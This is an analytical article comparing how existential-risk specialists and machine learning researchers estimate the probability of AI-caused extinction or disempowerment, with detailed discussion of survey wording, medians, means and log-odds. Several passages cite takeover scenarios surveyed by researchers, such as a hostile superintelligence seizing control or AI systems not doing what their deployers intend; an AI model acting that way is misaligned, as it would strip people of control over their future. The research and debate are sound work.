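# Catastrophe probabilities from existential-risk researchers and from their wider fields

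## The two kinds of sample and the three explanations for a gap

People who have chosen to work on preventing human extinction often give it a higher probability than researchers in the wider fields do. This gap is best measured for artificial intelligence. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016, asked authors at leading conferences a similar question. Their median answer was 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Direct comparisons are scarcer for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and for climate change the wider field may give the higher probability.

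The two AI questions were similar but not identical. The summit's organisers asked about catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while AI Impacts asked about AI alone and set no end date. Including every cause tends to raise the summit figure, and the 2100 cutoff tends to lower it. Any comparison of this kind depends on the outcome people had in mind, the period covered, and the method used to summarise their answers as one number.

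### Probabilities with no frequency behind them

A probability of human extinction is a subjective measure of how strongly a person believes it will happen. Someone who gives 25% should think extinction about as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack of cards. Probabilities for ordinary events can be checked by counting how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about a quarter of the days they gave a 25% chance of rain. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because human extinction has never happened, can happen only once, and would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

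Survival is also a poor test, because it would take three quarters of a century to observe and would only slightly favour the lower forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 25%. If humanity is still alive and in charge of its affairs in 2100, the first will have given that outcome 90% and the second 75%, so the evidence favours the first by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2 to 1. An observer who had thought the two equally credible would then put about 55% on the first forecaster and 45% on the second.

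People who give these estimates don't usually claim much precision for them. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), published a set of estimates in 2023 and advised readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, likewise calls the survey answers rough estimates in the organization's *FAQ*, and gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The first is that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even a rough guess can refute that. The second is that governments that speed up or restrain a technology are already acting on someone's guess about the future, usually an unstated one.

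### What counts as a catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which could include an inescapable dystopia. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People might live on after it, perhaps comfortably, and several respondents at the 2026 summit doubted that it would be an existential catastrophe if whatever took over kept human values. A global catastrophe is a disaster short of extinction, often defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a few years, though studies differ on the threshold. Neither disempowerment nor global catastrophe includes all cases of the other, because humanity could be disempowered without any deaths and could recover from a global catastrophe.

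One person can give quite different probabilities for these outcomes without contradiction, as Christiano's 2023 estimates show. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, meaning a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that decade. The 46% is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death from other causes (such as a more destructive war) and 15 for other permanent mistakes. An article could accurately report his probability of doom as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on how doom is defined.

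The machine learning authors' 10% is for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the outcome AI Impacts asked about. The closest match in Christiano's list is takeover plus the non-takeover deaths, or 31%, though this is approximate because he thinks some takeovers might not be terrible. AI Impacts deliberately combined extinction and disempowerment to capture any scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies, so nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 10% is literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in that they had other things in mind.

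### Periods, conditions and averages

A time horizon is the period that a forecast covers. A coherent person's figure for "ever" is at least as high as their figure for "before 2100", because the longer period includes the shorter one. A short horizon can hide how pessimistic a forecast is. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as reported in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His figure looks similar to the machine learning authors' but is far more pessimistic, because it covers only extinction and only ten years instead of all time.

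A ten-year figure can't be safely extended to a century either. Compounding 10% per decade from 2026 gives about 54% by 2100, but this assumes the danger is constant, which few people who worry about AI believe. Christiano, for one, expected nearly all of his takeover risk to fall within ten years of building powerful AI. Other statements give a time horizon but no probability. In September 2026 Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. This sounds more worried than his 2023 figures, but the size of the change can't be calculated without a new number.

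An unconditional question asks how likely a catastrophe is, all things considered. A conditional question asks how likely it is if something else happens first. In AI the condition is often the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the AI Impacts term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If a catastrophe requires HLMI, then

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe, given HLMI).

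Two researchers might agree that HLMI would bring a 30% chance of catastrophe but disagree about when it will arrive. If one thinks HLMI is 90% likely this century and the other thinks it is 30% likely, their unconditional estimates of catastrophe are 27% and 9%. A survey that asked only for the unconditional estimate would make them seem to disagree about how dangerous HLMI is. Estimates can also depend on assumptions about policy. Christiano's 15% estimate for a takeover by AI systems that humans build assumed realistic efforts to prevent it, and he would have said about 50% if there were no such efforts.

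The size of a gap also depends on whether medians or means are compared. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five respondents answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, with the last person contributing 12 of those 16 points. Real surveys show the same pattern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median on the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Between the summit and the machine learning authors, the medians differ by a factor of 2.5, while the means, 34% and 18%, differ by a factor of less than 2.

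Odds are p/(1−p), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so the summit median is three times the conference median in odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, 10% becomes −2.20 and 25% becomes −1.10, a distance of 1.10. The distance from 1% to 3% is almost the same, though the difference is 2 percentage points instead of 15. Log-odds are the fairer scale for rare events because going from 1% to 3% triples the estimate, and percentage points make that change look negligible. For the five respondents above, averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives about 7%, between the median and the mean.

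Christiano's variation between 33% and 66% is a factor of about four in odds, more than the factor of three that separates the two groups. One person's answer on one day is therefore weak evidence. Medians of large groups are steadier because individual variations partly cancel, which is why the groups are worth comparing.

### Who is in each sample

Risk specialists are people who chose to work on preventing existential or global catastrophes, such as AI safety researchers. Membership in the group depends on that purpose rather than on technical knowledge, and plenty of people outside it know more about machine learning or virology than many people inside it.

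A broad field sample consists of respondents whom surveyors pick from a whole discipline by a rule unrelated to views on risk. The surveyors start from a sampling frame, the list of people they might invite. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveyed people who had published at a top AI venue. Their views on extinction did not affect whether they were invited, but could have affected whether they answered.

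The groups overlap, since a safety researcher who publishes at a machine learning conference belongs to both. AI Impacts estimated a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers among respondents to its 2023 survey. The limit was 10.3%, the share who said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since nearly all safety researchers would presumably have picked that answer. If the specialists in a broad sample give higher probabilities than their colleagues, their presence makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

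Selection can bias the broad sample too. People join a field partly because they think well of it, and someone convinced in graduate school that machine learning was dangerous might well have gone elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys, which may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. This may be part of the reason that, in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of American adults. But AI experts may also have learned things that made them optimistic. The specialists' pessimism could likewise come from selection or from what they have learned.

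### Three explanations

The first explanation is self-selection, the tendency of people who already hold a belief to enter or stay in a group. Someone who thinks extinction has a 30% chance this century may change careers to work on it, while someone who thinks the chance is 1% will probably find other work. The group's average then reflects who joined, even if joining changed nobody's mind. Choosing to attend an event may be enough to sort people in this way. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate for AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers on the question the organisers had adapted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the self-selected audience as one likely reason, along with changes to the wording and answer format and the two years of AI progress between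 the surveys. If self-selection explains the whole gap, an outsider has no reason to move towards the specialists' view just because they are specialists. Some of them may still be right, but their joining the group isn't evidence of that. The broad sample shouldn't be trusted automatically either, because its members are also self-selected. The best guide would be an average over everyone who might have entered either group, taken before they sorted themselves.

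An exposure effect is a change in someone's estimate caused by studying the arguments and evidence about a risk. On this account, specialists once gave estimates much like those of others in their wider field, and changed them as they read. If the arguments are sound, a specialist's estimate is roughly what an outsider would reach after a few years of the same reading, so the outsider can defer to it instead of doing the reading. But years spent among vivid scenarios and worried colleagues could raise an estimate whether or not the arguments are any good, and then the less exposed group may be the better guide. So even a large exposure effect supports the specialists' estimates only if there is some reason to think that studying the risk brought them closer to the truth.

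Private information is evidence available to insiders, such as the staff of AI laboratories, but not to outside researchers. An engineer may have watched an unreleased model do something that no published paper describes. The L.A. Times reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, claimed both companies were playing down the potential power of what they were building. If he is right, outsiders are estimating from an incomplete record and should lean towards the insiders until the evidence is published, which should close the gap. Unlike the other two explanations, this one favours whoever has seen the evidence, whatever their job. Plenty of risk specialists work at universities or charities and see no more than the public does, while many laboratory employees didn't join out of concern about risk.

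Self-selection, exposure and private information can all operate in a single career. Log-odds are convenient for separating their effects because successive changes add. Suppose researchers in a field give a probability of 10%, while those who left it for risk work gave 15% on the day they left and give 25% now. The step from 10% to 15% is 0.46 in log-odds and is due to self-selection. The step from 15% to 25% is 0.64 and is due to exposure and private information together. A single survey taken after everyone has settled into a job would record the 10% and the 25% but not the 15%, so it couldn't separate the two steps.

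## How large the gap is for AI

In five polls since 2008, people who work on existential risk or who attended a conference about the future of AI have estimated the probability of catastrophe. The latest, the February 2026 summit survey, gives the best estimate of the current gap, a factor of 2.5 between the medians. The four earlier polls are mostly of historical interest. They suggest that a gap existed long before today's AI systems, and that its size depends heavily on which specialists answered and which outcome they had in mind.

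### Conference polls from 2008 to 2013

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal poll of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford that July. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median was 19% for human extinction from any cause and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI, which tied with molecular nanotechnology weapons as the highest for a single cause. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, which suggests that participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. The medians for nuclear war were 1% for extinction and 10% for at least a billion deaths.

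Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers and warned that some might have meant zero, which would make the true medians lower. They published neither a mean nor the number of people who answered. They also asked only about deaths, so the 5% doesn't cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013, so differences in wording can't explain the differences between their answers. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would one day exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They defined HLMI as able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than beating people at every task.

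Attendees at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 24% (72 of 111 answered). Attendees at an earlier conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave it a mean of 18% (43 of 88 answered). The means were much lower among the hundred most-cited AI authors (8%; 29 answered) and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (6%; 26 of about 250 answered). Müller and Bostrom published no medians for this question.

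They described the difference as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account the vast majority of the general-intelligence attendees did technical work. Members of both groups with high estimates had chosen to attend a conference on whether and how machines could match human minds.

The general-intelligence attendees also gave more probability to an "extremely good" outcome (28%, against 20% from the most-cited authors) and less to a neutral one. They expected AI to matter more in both directions, probably because they expected it to become more powerful. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors.

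The philosophers' 18% is harder to explain, because many of them were critical of large claims about AI. One possible reason is that they were asked to assume HLMI would exist, which was the thing they doubted. Another is that the firmest sceptics may not have answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had given a keynote at the conference, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents from two of the groups and got three more replies, but compared these only on when HLMI would arrive, not on how it would turn out.

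None of the four groups was a sample of risk specialists. The general-intelligence attendees mostly wanted to build such systems, and only seven of the 111 had come solely for the conference on risks. The threefold difference between their mean and the most-cited authors' mean is therefore a precursor of the gap that later surveys measured. Computer scientists were divided long before this. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from the early 1970s by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, in which about half of those who answered on the risk of a machine "takeover" called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

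### Safety researchers in 2020 and 2021

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) surveyed people who did specialise in the subject. In August 2020, 135 researchers were invited to take part, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety or governance. The organisations included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit known for its pessimism. Seventy-five researchers answered. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.

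Clarke, Carlier and Schuett defined the outcome broadly. It included extinction, wars that would not have become existential catastrophes without AI, and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

The survey's main purpose was to find out how respondents thought a catastrophe would happen, and they disagreed widely. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they gave probabilities to five scenarios. One was a single hostile superintelligence quickly taking over the world, and others involved war or deliberate misuse. The medians for the five were all between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other scenarios". But every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median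 self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

Since their first year in the field, 69% of the respondents had lowered their probability for the best-known scenario, a single hostile superintelligence. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that these respondents may have come to think other disasters would happen first, without finding this one less plausible in itself.

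In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He directly contacted MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, and reached staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI through a contact at each. Forty-four people answered. They estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of each of two causes. For too little technical safety research, the median estimate was 20% and the mean about 30%. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

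Individual answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% and 96%. They also differed by employer. On the intentions question, the five people who named MIRI as their employer had a median of 70%, which is 2.7 times the 26% median of those who named any other employer. OpenAI's respondents also had a median of 26%, and the 17 people who named no employer had a median of 35%. A survey of MIRI staff alone would therefore have produced a much higher "specialist" estimate than one that left MIRI out.

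Bensinger also recorded whether people did technical safety research or strategy, meaning work on governance and on how AI development might play out. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a claim close to the safety-research question a probability above 10%. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five, 11 gave an answer above 10%. These were 10 of the 15 who did technical work and one of the four who did strategy alone. Four people are too few to show that strategists are generally less worried.

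### Why these two surveys disagreed

The 2020 median was 10%, and nine months later Bensinger's medians were 20% and 30%. Differences in definition alone should have made the 2020 figure higher, because it included war and misuse, which Bensinger's questions largely left out. One of the 2020 organisers made this point when the two sides compared results, and thought the difference probably had several causes.

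The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey can explain only part of why its estimates were higher than those in the 2020 survey. MIRI staff made up 19% of the people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the 2020 survey. Removing the five of them lowers the mean on the intentions question only from about 40% to about 35%. Respondents from other named employers still had a median more than twice that of the 2020 survey, which surprised Bensinger.

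How the outcome was described seems to have mattered more. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, even though both sets of organisers meant roughly the same thing. The 2020 organiser suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as plain extinction, despite the definition supplied. Bensinger's wording could instead be read too broadly, to include a very good future that might have been far better. One person who answered 50% on the intentions question added that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%. Interpretation alone changed that person's estimate threefold, which is as large as the difference between the surveys.

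The answer formats also differed. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 organisers offered a menu of 33 options that started at 0.0001%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a menu leads respondents to think low answers are normal. His own survey may have encouraged high answers. He wrote it after an online argument about AI risk, and he noted that people who had followed the argument, or who knew he thought the risk was high, might have adjusted their answers.

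Chance could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. If answers to both surveys had about the same standard deviation as those at the 2026 summit, 24 percentage points, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The difference of about 7 points on the safety-research question could easily be due to chance, but the difference of about 17 points on the intentions question is very unlikely to be. The best guess is that wording explains most of the difference, and that the menu and who replied explain some of it. Testing this properly would require giving both questionnaires to the same people.

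### The 2026 summit

The February 2026 figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to have them published. The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A quarter of the respondents answered 14% or less, and a quarter answered 50% or more. Nine people gave at least 70%.

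Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains little of this spread. The organisers also asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The latest answer was 2045, so every respondent thought such AI would probably arrive long before 2100. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation. The rest must come mostly from different views about what would happen after such AI arrives, or from different ideas of what counts as disempowerment.

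The specialists' answers also overlap with those of the wider field. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 26% of machine learning authors in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 25%. That puts them at or above the summit's median.

The 59 may not represent risk specialists in general. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention. Critics in the field said the invitations favoured one intellectual circle within it, which one critic guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. It isn't clear which way this biases the median. The critics thought the under-represented groups included some highly pessimistic ones, such as people close to MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, but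 also academic machine learning researchers, who may be less worried.

### The surveys in pairs

The table compares each specialist figure with the closest usable figure from a broad sample. For the 2020 and 2021 surveys, that figure comes from the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, in which 1,321 people answered the general question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. A 2022 edition was closer in date, but the 2023 edition had nearly four times as many respondents. The wording should differ little between the two, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the earlier questions unchanged. The ratios of odds use medians, except in the 2012 row, where only means exist.

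| Specialist or conference group | Broad sample | Ratio of medians | Ratio of means | Ratio of odds | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford risk conference, 2008 (median 5%) | Most-cited AI authors, 2013 (mean 8%) | – | – | – | No: a median against a mean, and different outcomes |
| General-intelligence conferences, 2012 (mean 24%) | Most-cited AI authors, 2013 (mean 8%) | – | 3.0 | 3.6 | Partly: same question, but few attendees were risk specialists |
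| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 (median 10%, mean 23%) | Machine learning authors, 2023 (median 5%, mean 16.2%) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | Roughly: a broader outcome, and three years apart |
| Bensinger's safety-research question, 2021 (median 20%, mean 30%) | Machine learning authors, 2023 (median 5%, mean 16.2%) | 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 | No: lost value against extinction or disempowerment |
| Bensinger's intentions question, 2021 (median 30%, mean 40%) | Machine learning authors, 2023 (median 5%, mean 16.2%) | 6.0 | 2.5 | 8.1 | No: lost value against extinction or disempowerment |
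| Existential-risk summit, 2026 (median 25%, mean 34%) | Machine learning authors, 2024 (median 10%, mean 18.3%) | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | Roughly: nearly the same outcome, but any cause and only until 2100 |

The 2026 pair is the closest match, but its main weakness is that the summit figure includes causes other than AI. If a fifth of the specialists' 25% came from causes such as nuclear war and pandemics, their figure for AI would be 20%, and the ratio of medians would fall from 2.5 to 2. The gap would disappear only if other causes accounted for 15 of the 25 points. That seems unlikely for a group so concerned with AI, although one respondent said that most of their probability came from routes such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The summit's 2100 cutoff, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller.

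Ratios of medians can also change a lot when opinion shifts only a little, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5%, 10% and 25%, and a median can jump from one to the next. Between 2023 and 2024 the machine learning authors' median doubled while their mean rose by only about two percentage points. The choice of broad survey therefore matters. Pairing the 2020 specialists with the 2024 authors would give a ratio of 1, meaning no gap, and pairing the 2026 summit with the 2023 authors would give 5. The same swaps change the ratios of means much less, to 1.3 and 2.1.

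Dates matter for the 2026 pair too, because the two surveys were 14 months apart. If machine learning authors became more worried during that time, the gap on any single day would be smaller than the table shows. A broad poll from October 2026 doesn't show whether they did. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 9.7% expected AI's overall impact to be extremely negative. The 9.7% is a share of people, while the machine learning authors' median of 10% is a probability. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 25% can still expect AI to turn out well, and would then not be counted in the 9.7%.

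In the two roughly comparable pairs of estimates, from 2020 and 2026, the specialists' median is 2 to 2.5 times that of machine learning authors, and their mean is 1.4 to 1.9 times as high. In odds, the medians differ by a factor of two to three. Only the 2026 pair is of much use for judging the present gap, and its ratios are at the upper end of each range.

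## What lies behind the averages in machine learning surveys

Machine learning authors' estimates of the probability of extinction differ from one another far more than their median differs from the specialists' median. In the December 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, about a quarter of them gave a probability of 25% or more, and about a quarter reportedly gave 1% or less. In odds, 25% is 33 times as high as 1%, while the medians of the summit attendees and the authors differ only by a factor of three. Because the answers vary so widely, a claim about what the field thinks depends heavily on how one averages them.

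### How AI Impacts runs the survey

The organisers invited people who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues (the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). Portfolio reports that they emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. They analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The results came out in September 2026, more than 18 months after the respondents had answered. According to AI Impacts, the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents.

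Three of the survey's questions are directly about extinction or disempowerment. One is general and has no end date, another covers only the next 100 years, and the third is about a catastrophe that happens because humans can't control advanced AI. Each respondent gets one of the three at random, so the groups who answer them should differ only by chance.

Every respondent also gets a question much like Müller and Bostrom's about the long-run effects of HLMI, in which the worst of the five outcomes is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". As AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ*, this means everyone who finishes the survey has estimated the chance of something like extinction twice. In 2023 the median was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other.

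The 2024 median of 10% and mean of 18.3% are for the general question only. Portfolio also gives pooled figures for the three direct questions. Of the 1,489 people in the pooled group, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, and the mean was 18.2%. Pooling shouldn't exaggerate the level of concern, because a consistent person would not give a higher probability on either of the two narrower questions than on the general one. A catastrophe within 100 years, or one due to loss of control, is also a catastrophe caused by AI at some time.

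The 1% in the opening paragraph comes from the commentator Richard Hanania, who gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. These could describe either the general question or the pooled answers. Portfolio's pooled shares fit the upper two, because 51% of people gave at least 10%, which puts the median at 10% or higher, and 26% gave at least 25%, which puts the 75th percentile at 25% or higher. Portfolio's figures can't be used to check the 1%, so calculations that use it are less reliable.

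### Why the mean is nearly twice the median

When the median is 10%, answers can be at most 10 points below it but up to 90 points above it. In a group of a hundred, one person who switches from 10% to 90% raises the mean by 0.8 points, and eight people would have to switch from 10% to 0% to cancel that out.

The 2023 answers had this lopsided shape. Kauk (2026) used the individual answers to that year's general question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Their standard deviation was 23 percentage points, larger than their mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. At least one respondent in twenty therefore answered zero or a number that rounds to it, and at least one in twenty answered 70% or more. The highest 5% of answers contributed at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points.

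A similar calculation is possible for 2024. If Hanania's lower percentile applies to the pooled answers, a quarter of the authors gave no more than 1%, another 24% gave between 1% and 10%, and 25% gave from 10% to just under 25%. Even if everyone in these three bands had given the highest answer in their band, they would have contributed only 8.9 of the 18.2 points in the mean. The remaining 26% must have contributed more than half of the mean, with an average answer of at least 36%. If the three lower bands averaged a more realistic 0.3%, 5% and 13%, the top 26% averaged about 53%.

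The 2024 median could easily have been lower. About 760 of the 1,489 people in the pooled sample gave at least 10%, which is only about 15 more than half. If about 15 people had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, perhaps to 5%, and the mean would have fallen by only 0.05 points.

A median of 10% doesn't have to come with a long tail. Kauk put the general question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and got a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 2024 authors had the same median but disagreed much more, so a median alone is a poor guide to the extent of disagreement. Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgements, since the models probably echo published polls and other training data.

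### Three ways to summarise ten answers

Suppose ten researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 75%. Their answers have a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%, like the real ones. If the two highest answers had both been 25%, the mean would have been 6.5 points lower, at 11.7%, and the median would still have been 10%.

Another option is to average the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds (multiplying the odds of all *n* people together and taking the *n*th root):

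pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

For the ten researchers this gives odds of about 0.077, or a probability of 7.2%.

| Summary | The ten answers | With the top two cut to 25% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | What does the person in the middle believe? |
| Arithmetic mean | 18.2% | 11.7% | What should someone believe who thinks each respondent equally likely to be right? |
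| Geometric mean of odds | 7.2% | 5.5% | What is the best estimate if every answer is the same true figure plus random error in log-odds? |

The median is the right summary of a typical researcher's answer. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so the person who answered 75% could have said 26% or 99% without changing it.

The arithmetic mean suits an outsider who has no idea which respondents to trust. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one who has the right view, the outsider's probability of catastrophe is the mean of their answers. The 75% answer alone adds 7.5 percentage points to that mean. It deserves that much influence if the person who gave it is as credible as the others, but the survey can't show whether that is so.

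Pooling with the geometric mean of odds assumes that the ten people are all estimating the same quantity and that their errors tend to cancel. It also responds sensibly to new evidence. Suppose all ten learn something that triples their odds. The geometric mean then triples too, raising the pooled probability from 7.2% to 18.9%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 18.2% to 31.1%, which only about doubles the corresponding odds.

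The geometric mean is too sensitive to tiny answers. If the least worried of the ten had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would have dropped from 7.2% to 4.7%, while the arithmetic mean would have changed by only 0.01 percentage points. Few people have thought carefully enough about extinction to distinguish between those two answers. The geometric mean is undefined for the 2023 survey because some people answered 0% and others 100%, which are odds of zero and infinity. An analyst would have to replace those answers with less extreme ones, and the result would depend partly on the replacements they chose.

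The median and the mean are easy to confuse. The science news site IFLScience called the 2023 edition's median answer of 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean on the general question was more than three times as high.

### Two accurate headlines

A newspaper could accurately report either that most machine learning researchers think AI is unlikely to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, or that half of them think there is at least a 10% chance of it. In the 2024 edition, 74% gave the outcome a probability below 25%. The two reports are compatible because a 10% chance is low, but still very high for an outcome this bad.

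The words "at least" matter in the second headline because the median is exactly 10%, which means that no more than half of the authors gave a higher figure. The published shares show only that between about a quarter and a half of them did.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers "suggests not". Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This result can be consistent with the second headline because the two surveys measured different things. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about problems that seem nearly certain. The 2024 AI Impacts answers fit this reading. 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over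 the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The 3% figure is therefore good evidence of what researchers prioritize, but it tells us little about how likely they think an existential catastrophe is.

Hanania is right that the answers give an outsider no consensus to defer to. If the percentiles he cites are correct, the middle half of the authors put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 25%, and people at the two ends of that range could reasonably want very different amounts of caution. But he goes too far when he concludes from this spread that "the field can't agree on anything", since about three quarters of the authors put the chance at 25% or less.

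A low answer doesn't always mean that someone thinks AI is safe. A reader who commented on Hanania's article suggested that some optimistic forecasts already assume governments will ban or seriously restrict AI. A 2% estimate that assumes this would be no argument against regulation, because it depends on regulation happening. The general question has no end date, so expecting slow progress is not a good reason for a low answer. The surveyed authors' median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098. The organisers aren't sure why the dates are so far apart.

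### Authors who answer like risk specialists

About one machine learning author in four gave a probability at or above the 2026 summit's median, so the two groups overlap considerably. The quartiles of the two surveys imply that a randomly chosen summit attendee would have given a higher probability than a randomly chosen author between 56% and 87% of the time, and about 75% is a reasonable guess. If the groups held the same range of views, the figure would be about 50%, leaving ties aside. Knowing that someone is a risk specialist therefore helps somewhat in guessing their estimate, but in perhaps a quarter of such pairs the author is at least as worried as the specialist.

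The summit attendees also agree more with one another. The middle half of their answers runs from 14% to 50%, a factor of about six in odds, compared with 33 for the authors. Much of the difference comes from very low answers. No one at the summit answered below 5%, while a quarter of the authors apparently gave 1% or less. The medians differ because the specialists include proportionally fewer unworried people as well as more very worried ones.

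About 390 authors in the pooled AI Impacts answers gave a probability of 25% or more, compared with about 30 of the 59 specialists at the summit. If the invitees who didn't reply held the same views as those who did, an assumption that may well be wrong, roughly 4,000 of the people who published at the six venues in 2023 would give an estimate that high.

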